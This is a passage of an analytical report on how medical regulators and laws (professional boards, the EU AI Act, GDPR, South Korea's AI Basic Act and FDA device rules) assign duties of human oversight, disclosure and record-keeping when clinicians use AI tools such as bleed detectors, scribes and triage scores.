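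The AI guidance rests on older duties that do bind doctors, so the fact that it is not itself binding matters less than it might seem. Doctors already had to be competent, keep accurate records and protect patient confidentiality. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of US boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, according to the FSMB, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that an Australian tribunal frequently finds against doctors for the same failing. A tribunal considering a false AI-written note could therefore apply the ordinary rule about records without relying on the AI guidance.

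### The duties on an ordinary day

Under Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, a radiologist who uses an AI bleed detector should at least read the product information, including the tool's intended use, how the makers trained it, which populations they tested it on, its limitations and the settings where she should not use it. If the makers tested it only on adults, she has much less reason to trust a clean result on a child's scan. In its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), the Medical Council of New Zealand expects a general understanding but says doctors need not be experts in AI. FSMB asks for more, including knowledge of the tool's design and training data. Doctors often can't get this information, and FSMB seems to recognise this, since it also wants developers to disclose more about their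 training data.

She then has to check each output she uses. The FSMB says that failing to apply human judgment to any output violates a doctor's professional duties. Ahpra has nearly the same rule and says that approval by Australia's device regulator does not relax it. New Zealand's council asks doctors to check accuracy "as far as is reasonably practicable", which is less demanding and probably closer to how people work. The Brazilian resolution requires a doctor to compare the output with the patient's clinical picture, the scientific evidence and good practice. Only a doctor may make the decision, so overnight "no bleed" reports with no doctor involved would breach it.

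A family doctor's most frequent duty when using AI is probably correcting notes. AI scribes (note-writing tools) make errors that a tired reader could miss. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes a scribe that recorded a neurological examination that never took place, and another that listed an oral contraceptive prescription as being for a male patient. The invented examination is more dangerous than the contraceptive error, which is easy to spot, because it looks exactly like a good note and the next doctor may take it as proof that somebody tested the patient's reflexes. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia, in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024), requires doctors to review a scribe's draft before it enters the record, and considers them "liable for errors made by the AI scribe". Checking takes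 time, and HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, a checklist for practitioners in New South Wales, prompts them to allow for it in their schedules.

Regulators also want clinicians to record their use of AI, but they differ on how much detail to include. Brazil's council requires a doctor to note in the patient's file that AI supported the decision. CPSA wants the record to show how and when the doctor used AI. FSMB asks doctors to document how they used any result and, if they depart from a recommendation, why. A doctor who follows the recommendation need only "be prepared to provide a rationale". In New Zealand, doctors should record their reasons for rejecting a recommendation when the rejection has significant implications for the patient.

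Agreeing with the software takes one click and overriding it takes a written paragraph, so a rule meant to protect clinical judgment makes exercising that judgment slightly more work. Requiring a short reason for every consequential decision, whether the clinician agreed with the software or not, would remove the bias but add work. Brazil's resolution bars penalties for doctors who decline to follow an AI system, provided they act by the profession's technical and ethical rules. It also bars institutions from setting targets or policies that subordinate doctors' conduct. It is unclear whether the council can enforce this against a hospital. *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, by the law firm Machado Meyer, calls the council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems "questionable".

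The duty to protect patient data is the easiest to break by accident. AusDoc's *GP registrar who uploaded referral letter to ChatGPT nearly loses their job* describes a trainee family doctor who used the public chatbot to improve the wording of a referral letter without checking the practice's AI policy. The trainee admitted the mistake after realising it, according to *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI* by Avant, which gives Australian doctors legal help. British Columbia's college forbids putting identifying patient data into tools like ChatGPT. CPSA asks for a privacy impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to patients' information, whenever a practice introduces an AI tool into clinical work.

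Finally, clinicians have to report faults. The General Medical Council's core standards already required doctors to report dangerous incidents involving medical devices, and the 2024 edition names software and digital tools as examples. Brazil's resolution imposes a similar duty. If the bleed detector misses three bleeds in a month, a clinician who catches them still has to report the fault, because a colleague on the next shift may not catch the next one.

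### Telling the patient

Regulators agree that patients should generally know about the AI. They disagree about whether patients must also consent to it.

| Regulator or federation | What the patient should learn | When consent is needed |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB (United States) | When and how the doctor uses AI, and what it can and cannot do | Before the doctor applies a tool to the patient's care |
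| Ahpra (Australia) | That the clinician uses AI, in detail that fits the use | When the tool needs the patient's personal data, as scribes generally do |
| General Medical Council (UK) | The use of the technology, other options, uncertainties and limits | No separate rule for AI; the usual guidance on consent applies |
| CPSA (Alberta) | The tool's purpose, risks and benefits, and how the clinic protects privacy | For any AI tool in patient care; implied consent "not recommended" |
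| College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia | How far the doctor relies on the tool, how it works and its limits | For scribes, and generally for moving personal data out of the clinic |
| Conselho Federal de Medicina (Brazil) | Any use of AI, with an explanation that a human makes the final decision | No general requirement, but the doctor must respect an informed refusal |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | A simple statement for low-risk AI, explicit information for high-risk AI | For recording, for some sharing of identifiable data, and when AI plays a significant role in care |

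Most of these consent rules address privacy more than AI's influence on care. FSMB justifies its rule by noting that data from the consultation may go into the tool, and Ahpra warns that recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime. Only some regulators, most clearly New Zealand's, ask clinicians to get consent because the AI influences what happens to the patient.

Alberta's approach is the most demanding and the hardest to apply to the night case. A patient with a possible brain bleed may be unable to discuss software, and if the detector runs on every scan in the hospital, there may be no practical way to leave it out. CPSA partly accepts this. It says patients can opt out "when feasible", and otherwise the doctor should explain why they can't. That explanation gives the patient no real choice, so it seems more honest to call it disclosure. New Zealand's grading by risk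 looks like the better model because it reserves the longer conversation for cases where the patient might reasonably want different care.

Brazil's resolution is slightly inconsistent about how much doctors must disclose. One article gives patients a right to know when AI provides "relevant" support in their care, and a later article requires doctors to communicate and explain any use. A careful doctor will follow the broader requirement.

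### Two disclosure laws with opposite logic

Legislators have also written disclosure rules. Under California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and tell them how to reach a person, according to a law firm's summary on Inside Privacy. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout a chat or video, and at both the start and the end of an audio message. The law does not cover appointment and billing messages, or any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

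The exemption lets clinics substitute review for disclosure. Once a nurse has read the draft, it counts as her own message, and the patient need not be told that AI wrote the first version. This usefully encourages clinics to have somebody read the drafts, but it also encourages them to count a quick glance as a review. A patient who receives a message without a disclaimer can't tell how carefully it was read.

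In France, article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, introduced by the 2021 bioethics law, covers health professionals who decide to use a medical device with an algorithm trained on large amounts of data for prevention, diagnosis or care. They must make sure that the patient knows about the device and is told of any interpretation it produces. The article makes no exemption for output that the professional has reviewed, because it treats the information as something the patient is owed rather than as a warning about unchecked text.

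The two laws also cover different software. In the night case, the French radiologist must make sure the patient hears about the bleed detector. AB 3030 does not apply to the detector, because a flag on her screen is not a message to the patient. If a chatbot writes the discharge letter and nobody reads it before it goes out, California requires a disclaimer, but the French article would apply only if the chatbot counted as a medical device.

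France stopped short of requiring consent. *Amendement No 545* (Chiche, Bagarry and colleagues, 2021) would have required professionals to obtain the patient's express, free and informed consent in advance. It lapsed, probably because deputies adopted a rewrite of the same paragraphs by the bill's rapporteur, the member who steers it through the chamber. The rewrite, *Amendement No 1042* (Berta, 2021), required professionals to make sure that the patient had the information "beforehand", but the definitive text omits that word. The omission weakens the rule for planned care, where a patient might have wanted to object, but makes it workable in an emergency, since the radiologist can read the scan first and make sure the patient is informed later.

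The French duty falls on the professional who "decides to use" the device, which leaves a gap that particularly affects hospitals. If management bought the detector and set it to run on every scan, the radiologist could argue that she did not decide to use it.

### Checking a model that nobody can explain

Regulators usually say that a clinician has to check an AI model's output against the patient, but doesn't have to check the model itself. This is their reply to a clinician who might object that a duty to verify the output is unfair because the model's workings are hidden from her.

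FSMB would not ban "black box" tools, which are too complex for people to follow, because they may benefit patients greatly. It doesn't expect doctors to explain step by step how such a tool reached its recommendation, but it does expect them to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool got there and a reason why following or ignoring the recommendation meets the standard of care. British Columbia's college expects doctors to be able to explain to patients how their tools work and what the limits are. For an individual result, it expects doctors to be able to interpret whether the result is clinically appropriate, but doesn't ask them to explain how the tool reached it. CPSA suggests that doctors tell patients something such as "AI systems don't always explain how they reach their conclusions", and promise to review the findings against the patient's symptoms and history.

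British Columbia's test for an individual result is easier to defend than FSMB's. The radiologist trained for years to tell whether there is blood on the scan, but she can only guess how the software arrived at its flag, and a plausible guess may sound like understanding even when it is wrong.

The reply works well for scans and draft notes, where the clinician has something to compare the output with, but badly for risk scores. If the software gives a patient a high chance of deteriorating within a day, and the doctor examines him and finds him well, the score may be wrong, or it may reflect a pattern in his blood tests that no doctor would notice. Her examination can't settle which. The tool's record on similar patients would help, but a doctor can't measure that on a ward round, although a hospital can. Ahpra asks users or their organisations to test tools before clinical use, and FSMB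 wants hospitals and insurers that select tools to give doctors performance reports. These are sensible answers, but they depend on organisations that a medical board can't discipline, so the objection is at least half right for tools of this kind.

New Zealand's medical council has a stricter condition, that doctors should use AI only where they can accurately interpret its output for the individual patient. Read literally, this would rule out software whose main value is finding bleeds too faint for the radiologist to see.

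In the French parliament, Ménard (2021) proposed in *Amendement No 547* that algorithms used by doctors be legible and understandable to them. That amendment lapsed too, but the enacted article requires designers to make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works. The law doesn't define an adequate explanation.

### The American Medical Association's view

The American Medical Association (AMA) is a professional association that cannot license or discipline anyone, so its policies show what organised medicine in the United States wants. The AMA announced that delegates at its June 2026 annual meeting had adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Much of the new policy concerned insurers. Delegates want to stop insurers from using AI in place of a physician's review when refusing to pay for care.

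Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates "highly recommended" training before doctors use AI in medical records. They also told the association to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI. These laws would require such tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable evidence of safety and efficacy and suitable rules on liability. Delegates also asked for a study of proposals to license AI that performs clinical functions. The same meeting therefore rejected autonomous AI in principle but set conditions for its use, much as the World Medical Association had done in Porto. An AI that acts only at the treating physician's direction may not be very autonomous, which could be how the delegates reconciled the two positions.

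In August the association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which does not aim to preserve every task that physicians perform today. It names five lasting responsibilities: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing future physicians. As part of exercising clinical judgment, physicians stay responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks and for making decisions that fit the particular patient.

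The August framework allows work to be given to software, provided that physicians help decide which work. This is a reasonable claim to expertise, but also a claim to power over the work of nurses and developers. A medical board could enforce almost nothing in the framework, because it sets no rule on checking an output, recording its use or telling the patient.

### Complaints so far

Regulators have only recently begun to receive complaints about AI. HSJ (2026), a British health-service journal, reported in July that the General Medical Council had received eight in 2025, against eight doctors. The council closed six after an initial review and investigated two, and one of those investigations was still open. It received another six complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one more by July 2026, and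 opened a full investigation into one of the five.

A brief search for published disciplinary findings against clinicians over AI used in patient care found none, though some may exist. This is weak evidence about how often clinicians misuse AI. A patient who doesn't know that software read the scan can't complain about it, and if the radiologist misses a bleed because she trusted a clean result, the complaint will probably be about an ordinary missed diagnosis. Discipline can also be slow. The British oncologist's misconduct dated from March and April 2020, more than four years before the tribunal suspended him. At that pace, a tribunal might not rule until 2029 on something a doctor did with AI in 2025. Until there are such rulings, the radiologist has to guess how seriously a tribunal would treat one unread report.

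## Human oversight duties in AI and data protection law

A medical board can discipline a radiologist for signing a report without reading it, but not the hospital that gave her forty seconds per scan or the company that built the bleed-detection software. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI in all sectors, places duties on both organisations. The developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the "provider", must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, here the hospital, must assign people who are able to do so. An employed radiologist is neither, so these duties don't fall on her personally. A family doctor who runs a practice and buys an AI tool for it is a deployer.

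The duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, and some may never apply to medical devices. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts which decisions software may make about people on its own.

### How a medical device becomes high-risk

Under article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that one of the EU laws in Annex I requires an independent body to assess before sale, or a safety component of such a product. Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. Diagnostic software usually needs an independent assessment under the device rules, so the bleed detector is high-risk even if a radiologist checks every flag. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a narrow exception for devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

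The AI Act therefore relies on device law to classify risk. A developer that describes its product modestly enough to keep it in the lowest device class also avoids the oversight duties.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly by narrowing the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health still does. Software that cleans up images inside a CT scanner should count if it could erase a faint bleed, even though it may seem like a convenience.

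A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including triage of emergency patients. An AI score that ranks emergency department patients by urgency would qualify. The detector that moves scans up the radiologist's queue arguably would too, at least when the scans come from emergency patients. AI scribes usually won't be high-risk by either route.

### What the developer must make possible

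Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the developer to enable this "as appropriate and proportionate", so software that only displays a flag on a screen needs fewer oversight measures than software that acts alone.

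For the radiologist, understanding the limits would include knowing, for example, that the detector often misses thin bleeds along the skull or that nobody tested it on children. The same item covers monitoring the system for anomalies, which she can hardly do alone. If a scanner upgrade doubles the number of false flags, each radiologist sees only a few more per shift, but a weekly count would reveal the problem at once. A developer could build that count into the product.

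A flag from the detector is easy to misinterpret. Suppose the detector catches 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of clean scans, and that 2% of the night's scans show a bleed. Out of 1,000 scans, 20 have bleeds, and the detector flags 19 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 clean scans, so only 19 of its 117 flags are right, or about one in six. A radiologist who knows only that the detector "catches 95% of bleeds" could easily take a flag to mean a 95% chance of a bleed. For her to interpret flags correctly, the developer would need to tell her what share of them are right for patients like hers.

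The item on automation bias is the weakest. It requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough to satisfy that. It does not require the developer to measure how often radiologists accept a wrong flag, or to let them read the scan before the flag appears. The article's opening paragraph is more useful to a regulator because it requires the system, including its interface, to be designed so that people can oversee it *effectively*. An interface that hid the images behind three clicks would be hard to defend under that wording, whatever the manual said.

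If the flag appears only on the radiologist's screen, she can disregard it simply by reporting no bleed. Being able to reverse the flag matters when it has already had an effect. If it has triggered a page to a surgical team, somebody has to be able to call the team off, and if it has reordered the queue, she needs to be able to restore the order.

The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. If the software sends out "no bleed" reports overnight, someone has to be awake to notice that it needs stopping, and once it stops, the unsent reports have to go into a queue that a person will read.

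All of these are abilities, as in California's AB 1979, and article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output of a medical device. The same article has such a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, generally forbidding action on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The lack of a similar rule for medical devices suggests that the Act allows autonomous clinical AI, provided that people can watch it and step in. This is close to WHO's broad idea of human control and far from the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop approach.

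The developer can still impose a stricter rule. Under article 14 of the EU AI Act, it can build oversight into the software or specify measures for the deployer, and article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require radiologists to open the images before signing, a hospital that lets them sign without looking is in breach. Developers benefit from writing such instructions because they shift work and blame to the hospital. Some will probably require more checking than night-shift staff can do.

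### What the hospital must provide

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In the night case, competence means being able to read a head CT, so a clerk watching a dashboard would not qualify. Training has to cover this detector as well as radiology in general. The radiologist has authority if she can override a flag without asking a manager.

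"Support" may be the most useful word in article 26. The Act does not define it, but forty seconds per scan hardly seems like the necessary support for someone who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. This wording gives the radiologist a more direct argument than California's law, under which a court would have to interpret the "ability" to exercise judgment as including enough time to do so. However, article 26 also leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources.

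The article does not require the overseer to be a doctor. A small hospital with no radiologist at night could assign oversight to a radiologist in another city, or perhaps to an emergency doctor with some training in head scans.

The hospital must also monitor the detector, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and suspend use and tell the developer if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. The logs may record what the software flagged and when, which could help the radiologist in a later dispute. For uses in Annex III, the deployer must tell people that an AI system is helping to make decisions about them. A patient in an AI-run triage queue would therefore be entitled to know, but the CT patient would have to rely on other law, such as the French rule on informing patients.

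A deployer that breaches article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face a much smaller penalty than a private one, or none.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products such as medical devices. The Omnibus postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

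| Date | What happens under the amended Act | Who is affected in the hospital examples |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The duty on staff's AI literacy began; the Omnibus later softened it | Any hospital or practice that uses AI |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the Act | The detector's developer |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses | Developers and deployers of emergency triage systems |
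| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for Annex I products, including medical devices | The detector's developer and the hospital |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Possibly public hospitals |

The date for the bleed detector is therefore August 2, 2028. The date is less clear for a triage system that is also a medical device, because it is high-risk by both routes. Under the Omnibus, its developer follows the device assessment procedure, but the Omnibus doesn't specify which date applies. A cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier date.

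Until then, the hospital's main duty under the Act towards its own overseers concerns AI literacy. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus added that it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Many detectors will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. One unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt the whole model, so a hospital could buy a detector in 2029 without taking on these duties if the company sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. This gives developers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even though the software should improve as its errors are found. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030, but whether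 a public hospital counts as a "public authority" here may depend on the country.

### Whether medical devices will stay under the Act

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where products are subject to the full high-risk rules. The European Parliament had wanted to move them to Section B, where only a handful of the Act's provisions apply, not including articles 14 and 26. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper from a group that works on access to medicines, warned that devices would then keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful duties. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* conceded in May 2026 that the Council's position had prevailed. The final text did move machinery to Section B.

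The Omnibus did create a narrower exemption, which lets the Commission limit specific duties in articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection. That range includes article 14 but not article 26, so the detector's developer could be relieved of some oversight duties while the hospital kept all of its own. The Commission would first have to find equivalent protection in device law, which should be difficult for something as specific as automation bias.

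A separate bill would make a larger change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device regulations to move devices to Section B after all, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains. According to a June progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, though some wanted stronger powers to write AI requirements into device law. Ministers agreed on the revision on December 8, 2026, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reported. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' position would weaken AI safety requirements. These companies are not neutral, because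 they earn money from assessing devices, but they know the subject well. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, after which it and the Council must agree on a text.

The revision could easily become law before August 2028, in which case articles 14 and 26 might never apply to the bleed detector. The Omnibus requires the Commission to copy the Act's design requirements, including article 14, into machinery law, but does not require it to copy article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, developers would still have to make oversight possible, but no EU rule on AI would require the hospital to give the radiologist training, authority and support. Adding that duty to device law would be hard because device law mainly regulates manufacturers.

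### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The overnight "no bleed" reports look like clear examples of such decisions, because no human is involved and a wrong report could be fatal. The article does not cover a flag that the radiologist checks against the images. Cases are harder to classify when a person is formally involved but adds little.

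The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *SCHUFA* (C‑634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the applicant in almost all cases. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this was a finding of fact. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision,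 the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank would not have one to give.

The Court also read article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. An organisation therefore can't wait for a complaint before checking whether its staff are really making the decisions.

### A triage score that staff almost always follow

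Suppose an emergency department uses software to give each arriving patient an urgency score, and the nurses follow it in 98 cases out of 100. Applying *SCHUFA* here is inference and not settled law, because that case was about credit.

The argument that article 22 applies is fairly strong. Software produces the score with no human involvement. For a patient with a brain bleed, two extra hours in the waiting room are at least as significant as a refused loan, and probably much more so. If a low score nearly always means a long wait, the nurses seem to draw strongly on the score.

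There are good reasons to doubt that the Court's ruling extends to triage scores. The ruling refers to contracts, and triage is not a decision about a contract. The gap in protection is also smaller, because the hospital both uses the score and deals with the patient, who knows whom to ask for an explanation. More importantly, a bank may know little about an applicant beyond the file, but a triage nurse sees the patient. If she would have chosen the same urgency without the score, the score did not cause her decision. A 98% rate of agreement could therefore mean that the nurses defer to the software or that the software is good.

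A hospital could find out whether nurses are deferring to the score by having them record their own rating before it appears, at least for a sample of patients. If their ratings match the score 97% of the time, the hospital has good evidence to show a regulator that nurses are using their own judgment. If they match 80% of the time and the nurses then switch to the score, the score is determining the rating for about one patient in five. Telling nurses to override the score more often would lower the 98% agreement rate, but it would harm patients.

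Falling under article 22 would have more serious consequences for a hospital than for a bank. The article has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. But triage uses health data, so the decision is lawful only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. An unconscious patient can't consent. Elsewhere, the GDPR allows health data to be used to protect the life of such a patient, but that ground does not apply under article 22. Without a suitable law, the hospital would have to make sure that its nurses really decide. In their joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities described this as meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to what article 26 of the AI Act would require.

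### South Korea's supervision duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, so its duties applied to medical AI well before the EU's. The Act regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare and medical devices. Under article 34, a business that offers such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The business must also manage risks, protect users, keep records and, as far as technically possible, be able to explain the AI's results.

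The Korean duty is much less detailed than article 14. The statute does not mention automation bias or list what the supervisor must be able to do. A business that has taken equivalent measures under another law, such as the rules on medical devices, can rely on those to meet the duty.

The bigger difference is who has the duty. The Act binds businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that only uses a purchased detector appears to be a "user", which the Act protects, and the patient is a separate "affected person". On that reading, the developer must provide for supervision, but nobody has to give the radiologist time to supervise. Europe could end up in nearly the same position if medical devices are removed from the EU's AI Act.

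The penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

### What remains for national medical law

The EU treaties leave the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR determines which profession may diagnose a bleed, whether a doctor must approve each report, or how carefully she must look. National law also determines whether the radiologist was negligent, although an EU product liability directive covers defective software.

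A hospital can therefore comply with the AI Act and still break national law. If it ran the overnight "no bleed" reports with trained overseers, a working stop button and complete logs, it would probably satisfy article 14. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which reserves such decisions to doctors, would still forbid the reports. A member state that wanted to permit them would have to relax its medical law. Under article 22 of the GDPR, it would also need a law that authorises the automated decision in the public interest and protects the patients concerned, unless the hospital obtained each patient's explicit consent.

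## Medical device law and the line between advice and diagnosis

Medical device law applies to the product itself, usually before any clinician has used it. In 2016 the US Congress applied the rule to software by exempting some software for clinicians from device regulation, provided that the clinician can check the basis for its advice and need not depend on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, puts the number of authorised AI devices above 1,250, with radiology historically accounting for about three-quarters. Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria for exemption. If they conclude that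 it is not a device, they can start selling it without asking the agency. The FDA can act later if the developer was wrong, but by then clinicians may have relied on the software for months.

### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
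2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

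Criterion 4 comes closest to the rule that AI may inform but not replace clinical judgment. It depends on what the developer intends and provides, so the software does not become a device just because a doctor never reads the reasons for its recommendations. Similarly, California's AB 1979 protects a clinician's ability to exercise judgment but does not require her to do so.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency reads the criteria. Any software that interprets a scan fails criterion 1, even if it only takes measurements. Software that analyses a "pattern", meaning repeated measurements of a signal, also fails. For example, a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, while a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information.

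Under criterion 3, software may offer options, even ranked ones, but it may not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or aim to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the tool is for, what data it uses, how they built it and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and identify any missing data.

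Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA bases this on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop principle makes no allowance for time pressure. Because a hurried clinician is a weak safeguard, US device law adds a regulator's review before sale, but the clinician's duty to the patient stays the same.

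### What changed from 2022

McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) took the previous version of the guidance, from September 2022, as a sign that more decision support would count as a device. The same law firm's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the new version lets more products onto the market without FDA review, while *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental. Both descriptions are fair, because the FDA kept most of the tests but added a policy that could exempt many products in practice.

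That policy concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which fails criterion 3 as the FDA reads it. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic and one that presents a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

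The condition is hard to apply to diagnosis, because the doctor is trying to find out whether only one diagnosis fits. If the software shows one diagnosis and it is wrong, another diagnosis was appropriate, so the policy arguably never covered that output. But the developer had to decide whether the product qualified long before any doctor saw the patient.

The FDA also dropped time-critical use from its interpretation of criterion 3 but kept it under criterion 4, as two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The single-recommendation policy therefore still excludes tools for time-critical use.

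A smaller change affects criterion 2. According to the National Law Review, the 2022 guidance defined medical information about a patient as the type clinicians typically communicate in a clinical conversation. Under the 2026 guidance, other information can also qualify if accepted sources support its relevance. Developers can therefore use more kinds of data, including some that a doctor would not normally consider.

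### Sorting four tools

| Tool | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Device in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets, if it shows its source | No |
| Sepsis risk score with an alarm | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| CT bleed detector | Fails | Fails | Fails if it gives a specific finding | Cannot rescue it | Yes |
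| Language model that suggests a diagnosis | Meets, if it uses only text and single results | Doubtful | Meets for a list; a single diagnosis needs the new policy | Doubtful | Arguable |

Suppose software warns a doctor who has prescribed a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, for a patient with asthma. The software needs only the diagnosis and the drug's name, so it meets criteria 1 and 2. The FDA lists such warnings among its examples for criterion 3. If the alert names the drug label or guideline behind it, the doctor can quickly look up the reason, so the software is not a device.

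The second tool warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score that uses laboratory results and occasional blood pressure readings could meet the first two criteria, but one that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements fails both. Both scores are devices because a sepsis alarm is a specific output that supports an urgent decision. Timing alone can determine whether the FDA's new policy covers a tool. The policy covers one that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

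The bleed detector analyses a medical image, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output or how long the radiologist has to check it. This is slightly odd, because a flag on a scan is easier to check than a risk score. Criterion 1 therefore does not depend on how easily a clinician can review the output. It mostly preserves an older boundary, since the FDA had regulated image-analysis software for many years. A program that drafts a report from the radiologist's own findings can benefit from the new policy, but not if it also analyses the images.

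The language model is the hardest to classify. If it works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, it probably meets criterion 1. Under criterion 2, the FDA expects general medical information to come from guidelines, peer-reviewed studies or similarly verified sources, which is difficult to show for a model trained on a vast mixture of text. A version that retrieves and cites guidelines could show this more easily.

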